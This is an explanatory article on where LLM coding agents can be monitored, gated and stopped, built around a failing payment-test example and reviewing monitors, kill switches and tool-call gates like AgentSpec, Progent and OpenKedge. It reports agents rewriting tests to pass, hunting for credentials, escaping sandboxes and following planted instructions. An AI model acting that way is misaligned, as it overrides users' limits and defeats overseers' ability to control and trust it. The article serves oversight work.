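# Monitoring and Intervention Points in LLM Agent Reasoning Pipelines

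## How an LLM agent reasons and acts, and what can be watched or stopped

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." The model can call tools, such as a command line, a web search or a payment service, and receive the results. Companies use agents to write software and do research, sometimes for hours, and people can't follow every step. So the companies add monitors, which read part of what an agent does and score it for some property, such as whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for. They also need intervention points, where something outside the model can stop, alter or redirect the run before the next step.

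The model only produces text and never accesses files or networks directly. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and repeats the loop. Oversight depends heavily on this separation, because conventional code always processes the model's text before any action occurs.

An automated test of an online shop's payment code is failing, and a developer tells a coding agent to make it pass. The agent could repair the code, which is what the developer wants. It could also change the test so that it passes whatever the code does, or open a credentials file it doesn't need for the job, which holds the key to the shop's live payment account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in the company's own coding agent, includes a similar case from an internal incident log, in which an agent hit an authentication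 error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to finish the task but does things the user never authorised.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail but follow roughly the same order.

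At the start of a turn, the scaffold assembles the input text: the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the developer's request. All of this can be read before the model does anything, and this is the easiest place to prevent trouble. If the agent can't reach the credentials file, for example, no monitor has to catch the agent opening it. However, Bolin points out that the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

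Software then splits the input into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. For every token, the model's successive layers compute large arrays of numbers, called internal activations, before the corresponding word is produced. Whoever runs the model can record these activations and apply an activation probe to them, but a customer who uses the model over the internet usually can't. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text.

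The model's computation produces reasoning text, or chain of thought (CoT), which current models write while working and before they give an answer or call a tool. In the payment test, the model might write that the total is off by a cent because of rounding, or that editing the expected total would be quicker. The second remark would be very useful to a monitor, since the edit alone could look like routine maintenance. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that reading this text can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The text isn't a full transcript of the computation, because a model can also do latent reasoning, which affects the result but never appears as text. Not everyone can read the reasoning text, either. Codex receives a summary of it plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a company that runs Codex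 on its own machines can read only the summary, while OpenAI has access to more.

After reasoning, the model either writes a final message or requests a tool call. This is a control decision, a choice of whether to think further, call a tool, delegate, ask a person or stop. Whatever makes the decision is the controller. In the plain loop, the reasoning model is also the controller and makes the decision in the same stream of text as its reasoning (a fused pipeline). In some other designs, a separate component makes the decision, and engineers can log or overrule that component separately (a separated pipeline).

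Until the scaffold executes it, a tool call is only a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as the command line, and supplies arguments, such as a command to print a certain file. This is the natural place for a gate, a check that an action must pass before the scaffold carries it out. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists an event called PreToolUse, which fires before a tool call executes and lets the user's own code block it.

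If nothing blocks the call, the scaffold executes it and the action takes effect. In some of its training and evaluation work, OpenAI runs the model's actions on isolated virtual computers in the cloud, so the effects stay inside as long as the isolation holds. A developer's laptop offers less protection. The developer can easily restore an edited test file from version control, but can't recall a request already sent to the payment provider.

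In the last step, the scaffold appends the tool's output to the existing input, which stays unchanged, and queries the model again. Reading the credentials file changes nothing on disk, but once the result comes back, the key is part of the model's input at later steps, and the model can copy it into any later command. There is still time to intervene after the tool runs and before the model receives its output. Anthropic's system scans tool results at this point for planted instructions and attaches a warning. A scaffold could also blank out anything that looks like a key.

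The loop repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that. The full record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory. Developers choose how much of it a monitor can read. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the whole conversation, including chains of thought and tool outputs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Anthropic's pre-action classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, on the theory that an agent's justifications could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

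### Long runs and subagents

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle in one call. When a long run fills the window, the scaffold compacts the history by replacing it with something shorter. In Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. In Codex, OpenAI's servers return a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user can't read.

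Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that only later turn out to matter. For the coding agent, the lost detail could be the developer's instruction to leave the live account alone, or the fact that the agent opened the credentials file forty steps earlier. A monitor that reads only the agent's current context would lose it too, so it needs its own copy of the pre-compaction record. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists events just before and after compaction where outside code can run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that for OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic, an AI reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work.

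A lead agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, which starts with its own empty context window. The subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so a monitor that reads only the lead agent's trajectory misses nearly all of the delegated work. A monitor attached to the subagent can mistake the lead agent's instruction for the user's, because it appears where the user's message normally would. For example, if the lead agent writes "use the live key to check the payment", that looks like an explicit request from the user. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the lead agent delegates a task, while the instruction can still be compared with what the user asked for, and again when the results return.

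### Observing, intervening and the last useful moment

A monitor can flag an agent's behavior without stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a human responder began a review three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not halt automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, that staff were unsure whether it should have, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

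Checks also differ in when they happen. A synchronous check holds up an action until there is a verdict. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which a second AI system reviews each proposed action. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and passes the case to a person. An asynchronous check happens after the action, while the agent carries on or once it has finished. It adds no delay and has more of the trajectory to work with, but it finds problems only after they have happened. In an extreme case reported by Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI found out on 11 August, almost eight weeks later.

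Synchronous checks delay every action they cover, so designers leave some actions out. In Anthropic's first published design for Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because version control can undo them, and file reads skip it because they change nothing. Under that design, the coding agent could repair the code, rewrite the test or open the credentials file with the ordinary file-reading tool without a classifier check. The classifier would run when the agent tried to use the key in a shell command or a web request.

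The last useful moment to stop the payment is after the model has proposed the call and before the scaffold sends it. Once the payment has reached the provider, nothing the scaffold does to the agent can reverse it, and a refund is a second transaction that depends on other parties. A file edit on the developer's machine, by contrast, is reversible, so the developer can review it the next morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm along similar lines, from 0 for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

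Asynchronous monitoring can be good enough when the serious effect comes late in the run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the incident in a simulation and says its upgraded monitoring would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result deserves some discount because OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already knew about. A 30-minute delay would also be too long to stop a payment that the agent sends in its next tool call.

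The same reasoning applies to stopping an agent. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each request for model output in its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of someone telling the service to end it, and that if the service itself fails, it denies all requests. This would have shortened the September episode considerably. However, Control Room works by blocking the model's next output, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running without the model. A script that the coding agent had already started could go on sending payments.

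### How to measure a monitor

Suppose the shop's developers run the coding agent 1,000 times on tasks like the payment test, and in 10 runs it opens the credentials file. The base rate of the bad behaviour is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A monitor reads all the runs, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the credentials file | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Did not open it | 22 | 968 | 990 |
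| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags, here 22 of 990, or about 2.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 30, or about 27%. Although the false positive rate sounds low, reviewers still get nearly three false alarms for each real one.

Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on the base rate. If the agent opens the file in only 10 runs out of 10,000, the same monitor still catches 8 of them, but it now also flags 222 good runs, and precision falls to about 3.5%. The monitor is no worse than before, but because the behaviour is rarer, nearly all the alerts people read will be false alarms.

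Anthropic has published such figures for its pre-action classifier. The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (83% recall). The miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases (a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%). There is also a trade-off between missing fewer dangerous actions and blocking fewer ordinary calls. The classifier's first stage, which is deliberately cautious, missed only 6.6% of the same dangerous actions when scored alone, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Precision can't be calculated from these figures alone, because Anthropic collected the dangerous actions separately and the figures don't measure how often such actions occur in normal use. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in six of the full system's blocks would be justified.

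A person who approves each action is also a monitor, and their recall can be measured. In a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission prompts of a coding session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even allowing generously for both, a person's approval is weak evidence that anyone has checked the action.

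## Finding where control decisions are made

Before deciding where to put monitors, a designer needs to list every control decision in the pipeline and which part of the system makes each one. In the shop's coding agent, the model makes choices about thinking, tools, delegation, questions and stopping. The scaffold decides when to compact the history, whether to retry a failed call, which commands need the developer's approval and how many turns the run may last.

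Different parts of an agent system can make the same decision, such as when to stop. *AgentLoop* (2026), a proposal for better stopping rules, observes that agents usually stop because they exhaust a fixed budget, reach the end of a predefined workflow or rely on the model's judgment. If the coding agent stops at turn 50 with the test still failing, it probably reached a turn limit set in a configuration file. If it stops at turn 12 and reports success, the model decided to stop, and anyone who doubts the report has to look at what the model was doing.

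### The distinction in symbols

Let s be the state at one step, meaning everything the model receives as input: the request, the history and the latest tool result. Let z be the reasoning text, c the control decision and a the action itself, such as the full text of a tool call. In a separated pipeline these come from different places:

- The model writes the reasoning, z ~ p(z | s).
- Code, or another model, computes signals from the state and the reasoning, u = f(s, z).
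- A rule maps the signals to a choice, c = k(u).
- The model or the code produces the action, a ~ p(a | s, z, c).

The sign ~ means that the left side is drawn at random from the distribution on the right, since a model can write different text from the same input. The rule k is deterministic, so the same signals always give the same choice. A signal is any fact or number the rule can use, such as whether a proposed edit touches a test file. For the coding agent, k might be to consult the developer when the edit touches a test file, stop after three failed attempts, and otherwise continue.

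In a fused pipeline, a single model draws all three together:

(z, c, a) ~ p(z, c, a | s)

The two are mathematically closer than they look, because the chain rule of probability splits the fused distribution into p(z | s) · p(c | s, z) · p(a | s, z, c), where the middle factor is the control decision. But in a fused pipeline that factor exists only inside the model's parameters, the learned numbers that also produce everything else the model writes, so there is no separate k that an engineer can inspect, edit or run on its own.

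### Four designs and one failing test

In a coded workflow, an engineer writes the sequence of steps as ordinary software and the model supplies the content of each step. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) draws the boundary at whether a model composes the sequence during the run, so a coded workflow may still have conditional branches. For the payment test, the code could run the test, give the model the error message, ask for a patch, reject any patch that changes the test folder, run the test again and send the case to the developer after three failures. The model can still write a bad patch, but it can't choose to open the credentials file because no step offers that choice.

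Real workflows often leave a few choices to a model. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a planning assistant in which a router agent classifies each request and passes it to a specialist agent. The workflow has human checkpoints at fixed places, so the system can't modify its stored description of available capabilities until the user approves. This checkpoint stays in place even if the router misclassifies a request and sends it to the wrong specialist.

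The plain agent loop described earlier, in which the model reasons and then acts, descends from ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. In the payment test example, the model might write that the expected total looks wrong and, in the same output, request an edit to the test file. The model has already chosen its action before the scaffold has any output to parse. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) therefore recommends adding a "governor" in safety-critical settings, which checks that each proposed action is correctly formatted and complies with policy and, where feasible, simulates the action before it runs.

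An agent with a separate planner and executor makes most of its decisions at the start. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) argues for this separation because one model that handles both long-range planning and individual steps tends to make worse decisions. In ReWOO, which *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the starting point for such designs, the planner reasons without waiting for tool results. A plan for the coding agent might be to run the test, read the rounding function, patch it and run the test again. A person or a program can confirm before execution that none of these four steps involves credentials. The plan is also complete before any tool runs, so text planted in a file or web page can't easily add a step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an automated verifier use a different model, prompt or persona from the planner, to reduce the risk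 of both making the same mistake.

However, an executor can still take actions that nobody approved while carrying out an approved plan. For example, an executor given the step "read the rounding function" may search the whole disk if it can't find the function. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that a generic ReAct executor may not preserve the structure of the plan it receives, and that hierarchical plans are particularly hard to preserve. Plan approval is therefore a much stronger control when the executor is fixed code than when it is a ReAct agent, which runs a small fused pipeline within each approved step.

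In the fourth design, developers train a reasoning model to decide when to think, call tools and stop. They commonly use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its attempts turn out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), an essay on where control is located in AI systems, describes how this training can absorb control logic that used to be in the surrounding software, including tool choice, stopping criteria and error recovery. On the payment test, the model might run the test, read three files, rewrite the expected total, rerun the test and report that it passes. This trajectory looks much like a ReAct trajectory, but an engineer who dislikes how the agent recovers from errors may find no recovery code to edit, and would then have to change the instructions or retrain the model. According to the essay, agents are likely to move in this direction, which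 would improve performance but leave outside overseers with less leverage.

| Design | What chooses the next step | Before the first tool call | Between reasoning and choice | Before a tool call takes effect | At the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded workflow | Code, with some branches that depend on model output | Review the entire sequence | Yes, at every branch | Yes | Code decides, so engineers can add any check |
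| ReAct loop | The model, within the scaffold's limits | Restrict tools and folders | No, both arrive in one output | Yes | The scaffold can check the final message and set a turn limit |
| Planner and executor | The planner, then the executor within each step | Review the plan | Only between the plan and its execution | Yes, if the executor's calls pass through a gate | Compare the results with the plan |
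| Trained reasoning model | The model | Restrict tools and folders | No, unless the operator interrupts the output midway | Yes | The scaffold can check the final message and set a turn limit |

### A working test of separation

A practical way to classify a pipeline is to take one control decision and check whether an engineer can log, replace and overrule it without regenerating the reasoning. Product descriptions aren't much help, since terms like "modular" and "multi-agent" give little information about what makes the control decisions.

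Suppose the coding agent's rule is to ask the developer whenever an edit touches a test file. The log shows the signal (the edit touches a test file) next to the choice (ask). An engineer who wants to replace the rule can write a stricter one, run it over last month's saved signals and count how many extra questions it would have produced. The engineer can also overrule the rule in a single run by changing "ask" to "continue" and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

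With the trained reasoning model, the scaffold can log the tool call, but there is no decision rule to run on old records. The scaffold can block the edit, but it must then return to the model for another decision, which comes with new reasoning. This veto gives less control than a replacement because the model still picks the alternative. An operator who runs the model on their own machines could cut off the output after the reasoning and insert a different choice. The model would then continue from reasoning that argued for something else, which makes its next action hard to predict.

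Both situations can occur in one system. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) builds controllers for customer support and other repetitive work. The controller reduces a conversation to a few facts, looks up the best move in a precomputed policy and sends it without calling the model. The model writes only the turns that the policy doesn't cover. If the model tries to hand a customer to a human while there are still checks to make, the controller blocks the message and asks the model again. It does this at most three times per conversation, after which the hand-off goes through. The controller's own moves therefore pass the test, but it can only temporarily veto a hand-off that the model proposes. An inventory needs an entry for each decision, and sometimes a separate entry for each way the decision can be made.

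*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a decision model that picks from a list of allowed moves and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold and the move is executable, the system carries it out; otherwise a stronger language model takes over. An engineer can change the threshold without changing either model, but every case below it goes to the stronger model, which reasons and chooses in one stream. In *Operon-S1* (2026), a system for biomedical agents, several interchangeable controllers supply probabilities to one policy. When the stop probability reaches 0.8, the policy sends a reminder, and at 0.9 it can force a final answer if other recorded conditions hold. Because the policy and its thresholds stay the same, engineers can compare controllers by their probabilities alone.

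### Decision-Centric Design

The most direct argument for separation comes from Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, an IBM Research paper from April. Sun divides each decision into signals, a policy that maps them to a choice and the execution of that choice, which correspond to u, k and a above. In one common form, the policy considers only the choices that current constraints permit and takes the one with the highest utility:

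U(c) = R(c) − λ₁C₁(c) − λ₂C₂(c) − …

Here R is the expected reward, each C is a quantity to keep low, such as delay or money spent, and each λ is the weight given to that quantity. The experiments use simpler threshold rules. They compare the separated design with a single prompt that has a model choose the next step. They mostly use Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model.

**Calendar scheduling.** The system has to create a calendar event with the right date, start time, duration and attendees, from a request that may leave out any of them or mention them vaguely ("Jack's usual slot"). It has six turns, and at each one it either asks the user a question or creates the event. In the separated version, a model call marks each field as known or unknown, and code divides the number of known fields by four to get a sufficiency score. The policy creates the event only if the score is 1, and after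 a failed attempt it must ask a question before trying again. Sun repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Success rates were as follows:

| Missing fields | Granite, single prompt | Granite, separated | Llama, single prompt | Llama, separated | Llama, separated, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
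| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Llama's 75% success rate with one missing field is odd, because the same system did better with two missing. Sun traced the problem through three logged values. The sufficiency score of 0.75 was correct, as was the list of missing fields, which contained only the duration. The policy correctly chose to ask a question. But the component that writes the questions asked for the meeting's start time, which the user had already given. When Sun told that component to ask only about the listed fields and changed nothing else, success rose to 100%. If the system had used a single prompt, an engineer would have seen a bad question but had no separate record of whether the model had misunderstood the request or only worded the question badly.

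The success rates are less convincing because the separated version asks about all missing fields in one question and keeps a permanent record of confirmed fields, while the single prompt is short and does neither. A more careful prompt might close part of the gap.

In the graph disambiguation task, the system must find one person among 200 from a partial description. It can ask for another attribute, look at a candidate's full profile, or reject a candidate and try another. Sufficiency is 1 divided by the number of candidates left, and a correctness signal estimates how plausible the last profile was. After an implausible profile, the policy tries the next candidate if few remain and asks a question if many do. The separated version succeeded in all 20 runs of each of five scenarios. With 13 initial candidates, the single prompt succeeded in 85% of runs, or 95% when it included a description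 of the policy. In the hardest scenario, it succeeded in 35% with or without the description, compared with 60% for a system that simply kept trying.

That last scenario is rather artificial. Sun inserted ten people into the data so that one wrong guess would let the controller eliminate another candidate. The controller tracked this, but the prompted model didn't have the updated information when it needed it. A scaffold could put the new count in the prompt without separating anything. The added policy description also gave only two loose pieces of advice and omitted the code's thresholds, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a model follows a fully stated policy.

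In the retrieval task, the system has three passages from a keyword search and must either stop or fetch more, up to nine, before answering a question. It succeeds if the final set contains the answer. On the 50 questions where the right passage appeared only after further searching, the single prompt succeeded 12% of the time. When the same model instead scored whether the passages contained the answer, and a fixed rule stopped the search at a score of 0.8, the success rate was 86%. A results table in the paper gives 14% and 88% instead of 12% and 86%. In 28 of the single prompt's 44 failures, the model wrote that the passages did not contain the answer but stopped anyway.

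Those 28 cases are the paper's best evidence that assessment and choice are separate, because the assessment was right and the choice contradicted it. The headline success rates are harder to interpret because Sun selected these 50 questions as ones where more searching would find the passage, so a rule that always fetched the maximum would have scored 100%. Better evidence that the score is informative is that the rule fetched extra passages an average of 1.34 times for these questions and 0.62 times for the easy ones.

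Sun also used the saved scores to test other thresholds without running a model again. For a controller that combined the model's score with a measure of text similarity, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased success on the 50 questions from 78% to 92%, but also caused more needless searches on easy questions. In the hardest group, 40 of that controller's 41 failures happened because the search never found the right passage, so no change to the stopping rule could have fixed those 40.

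Sun concedes that stronger models may narrow the performance gaps, and Vatsa and Eiers have evidence that they do. On 114 simulated phone-support tasks, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 31 alone and 102 with the controller. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 alone and 113 with it. Vatsa and Eiers also tested a much fuller written policy than Sun's. It specified the order of checks and the wording of every message. With this policy in its prompt, Qwen solved 99 tasks, nearly as many as when the controller carried out the policy.

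For oversight, though, it matters whether anything enforces the policy. In a separate experiment by Vatsa and Eiers, a controller suggested when a coding agent should stop but didn't force it to, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. Some of the suggestions may have been poor, but a stop instruction that the agent rarely follows isn't an intervention point.

### The case against separation

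A rule can't be more reliable than the signals it uses, and those signals often come from a model. In one of Sun's calendar runs, the user asked for a meeting with "the usual team", and the model call that checks the fields marked the attendees as known. The policy applied its rule correctly, but the signal was wrong. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes signals from the model's internal activations to predict whether the model should ask for clarification, use a tool, abstain or answer directly. An engineer can easily see the resulting choice, but not the reasons behind the prediction.

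The coding agent needs both kinds of signal. Ordinary code can check whether an edit touches a test file by comparing file paths, but deciding whether the edit is within what the developer asked for requires judgment. If the model that proposed rewriting a test also makes that judgment, it may approve the rewrite for the same reasons it proposed it. Separating approval from proposal would then record the bad decision clearly but not prevent it.

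Separation can also make an agent perform worse. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested GPT-4o on tool-use tasks in three arrangements: one model doing everything, a planner and executor with shared memory, and a planner, executor and memory on separate servers. Each task included 6 to 25 distractors. With few distractors, the single model scored higher than the fully separated system on all five quality measures, including tool parameter accuracy (8.08 against 7.12 out of 10) and planning (4.77 against 4.63). With 15 tasks per configuration, the smaller differences could easily be noise. Sompalle suggests that the single model benefits from seeing the raw record of its own actions.

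Sompalle argues for separation at high distraction because the single model's running time grew 3.24-fold, while the fully separated system's grew 1.38-fold. But the single model's time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the separated system's from 189 to 260, so the single model was still faster under the heaviest load. All three arrangements completed every task. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Dividing roles among servers isn't the same as putting control decisions into a rule, so the study is only indirect evidence about the latter.

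The drawbacks of separation probably depend on how repetitive the decisions are. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) reports that in a version of the game Battleship, planning in ordinary code, without any model calls, raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) claims 100% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone-operation tasks, for a system that divides the work among five model-based agents and three pieces of fixed code. That system also verifies its actions and has a mechanism for recovering from errors, so the result can't be attributed to the division of labour alone.

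Software work is much less repetitive. When Vatsa and Eiers replayed a controller over a coding agent's records of fixing real bugs, its rules could have determined only 15 to 22% of the turns, mostly repeat runs of a test the agent had already written, leaving nearly all the interesting choices to the model. Changing the interface can also have side effects. *The Devil Is in the Interface*, which draws on 11,700 coding-agent trajectories, found that agents behaved differently when their tools had similar capabilities but a different design. An engineer who moves a decision out of the model should therefore expect to retest the agent, including the parts that didn't change.

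Separation arguably matters less than it seems, since even a fully fused model acts only through the scaffold. A gate in front of the tools therefore works with all four designs. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes one that approves, revises, blocks or escalates each proposed decision and records both the proposal and the outcome. For a payment, a gate like this probably matters more than knowing how the model arrived at the request.

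Some important control decisions never produce a tool call. If the model decides not to ask the developer whether it may change the test, the scaffold receives an edit and no sign that asking was an option. If the model stops too early, the scaffold receives an ordinary final message. A rule in separate code would have recorded that the edit touched a test file and that the decision was to continue without asking. For the coding agent, it seems sensible to leave searching and writing code to the model, put a gate in front of calls with lasting effects, and have code decide when to ask the developer and when to accept that the job is finished. Before accepting that the job is finished, the code can run the original version of the payment test, which the agent has had no chance to edit.

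## Checking tool calls before they take effect

Checking tool calls before they run works even in a fused pipeline, because the model can act only through the scaffold. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules at the tool call for this reason, and because the call's fixed format of a tool name and typed arguments suits exact rules, unlike free-form reasoning.

The gate has to cover every route by which the agent can act. Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools without changes to the agent, but tools built into the agent bypass the proxy. The agent's final message isn't a tool call either, so a gate on tools can't stop the agent from falsely reporting that it fixed a bug.

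### Fixed rules and permissions

The simplest gates compare a proposed call with rules that someone wrote beforehand. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all be true) and an enforcement (what happens then). For the shop's coding agent, a rule against quietly rewriting tests could look like this:

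```
rule @ask_before_changing_tests
trigger edit_file
check
    is_test_file
    changes_assertion
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes an edit, the scaffold holds the call and evaluates both conditions, which are short Python functions. The first checks the file path. The second compares the old and new text and returns true if a line that states an expected result has changed. If the agent tries to lower the expected total from 40.00 to 39.99, both return true and the developer gets a question. If it only corrects a comment in the same file, the second returns false and the edit goes ahead.

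AgentSpec can also apply rules after a result comes back and when the agent ends the task. The shop could use an end-of-task rule to rerun the original payment test. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the run, send the violation back to the model so that it plans something else, or carry out a predefined action.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents in 25 categories, and claim that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Their results by category add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which, on inspection, the agent hadn't written the flawed code it was asked for. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs to be harmless, so about 83% of the flags were right. These results are good for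 rules that take about 3 milliseconds to evaluate. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules would catch risks that nobody had described in advance.

Language models can also write the rules. Given a tenth of the risky code examples, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87% of the rest. Some of the failures occurred because the model copied the examples too closely and wrote rules that protected only the configuration files named in them. For a household robot, the model wrote a rule that was too broad, turning a guideline about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant.

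AgentSpec lets a call proceed if no rule applies to it, so the shop would have to think of the credentials file in advance. Progent has the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. Its policy for the payment test might contain three rules:

- Allow `run_tests`.
- Allow `read_file` if the path starts with `src/` or `tests/`.
- Allow `edit_file` if the path starts with `src/`.

No rule allows the agent to open the credentials file, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message with the reason and a request to try something else. Policies can also contain rules that forbid a call, and these take precedence over rules that allow it.

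Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request. Progent therefore has a language model draft it from the developer's request, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have planted. As the run goes on, the model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

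A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy can take effect automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. If the agent learns that only one source file matters, the policy can narrow to that file automatically. If the rounding function turns out to be in a shared library outside `src/`, someone has to approve the wider access.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool results, attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent 39.9% of the time. The initial policy alone reduced this to 2.5%, and Progent with updates reduced it to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. For the 1.0% result, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent the worst case, a user who agrees to everything. The protection in that test therefore came from the policies the model wrote, and the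 solver's guarantee contributed nothing. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an update based on a poisoned tool result may loosen those policies. Even without a poisoned result, the shop's instruction "Make the payment test pass" doesn't settle whether the agent may edit the test, so a model that drafts the policy has to guess.

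### Treating the model's output as a proposal

Comparing names and paths can't establish whether shutting down a server is sensible, because that depends on what the server is doing. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, propose a gate that looks up such facts before anything runs. Their prototype, OpenKedge, handles agents that manage cloud infrastructure, in these steps:

1. Software replaces account numbers, network addresses and other identifying details with temporary labels such as Node-A7x, and gives the model this disguised description of the system.
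2. The model returns an intent, which consists of an action type, a target label, parameters and a written justification. An example is to terminate Node-A7x because it has run out of memory.
3. A policy engine looks up the real machine and tests the intent against fixed rules, such as limits on destroying production systems.
4. A consistency check compares the justification with live measurements. If the stated reason is high processor load and the actual load is 15%, the intent fails.
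5. If the intent passes both checks, software translates it into a real command and runs it with a credential that expires when the action is complete.
6. The system records the intent, the decision, the action and the context in a log. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering easy to detect.

The decision is E = E_policy ∧ E_consistency, where each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a check can't finish or a component breaks, the action doesn't run.

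He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The policy engine blocked 2,325 of these (the 93% in the paper's abstract), and the consistency check blocked the other 175. The whole process added a median of 12.4 milliseconds, including 6.8 for the policy engine, and took no more than about 21.7 milliseconds for 95% of requests.

The delay is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to write its next step. The perfect blocking rate is harder to trust, because He and Yu built the gate and also assembled the unsafe requests. They don't report a false positive rate, but they mention replaying all 7,500 harmless actions after execution, which implies that the gate blocked none of them. If the gate sorted all 10,000 cases correctly, probably few of them were borderline.

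The consistency check is also meant to catch only false reasons. An agent that rewrites the payment test "because the total is off by a cent" has given a true reason, so the check would not flag the rewrite.

The more useful idea for the shop is that every change to the outside system must go through the gate. He and Yu assume this in their guarantees and enforce it by giving only the gate the credentials needed to make changes. If the shop moved its live payment key from the developer's laptop to a service like this, the coding agent would have no key to find and could only propose a payment. The shop would have to run another service and list the types of action it permits. This approach suits payments and servers better than a command line, where one command can do almost anything.

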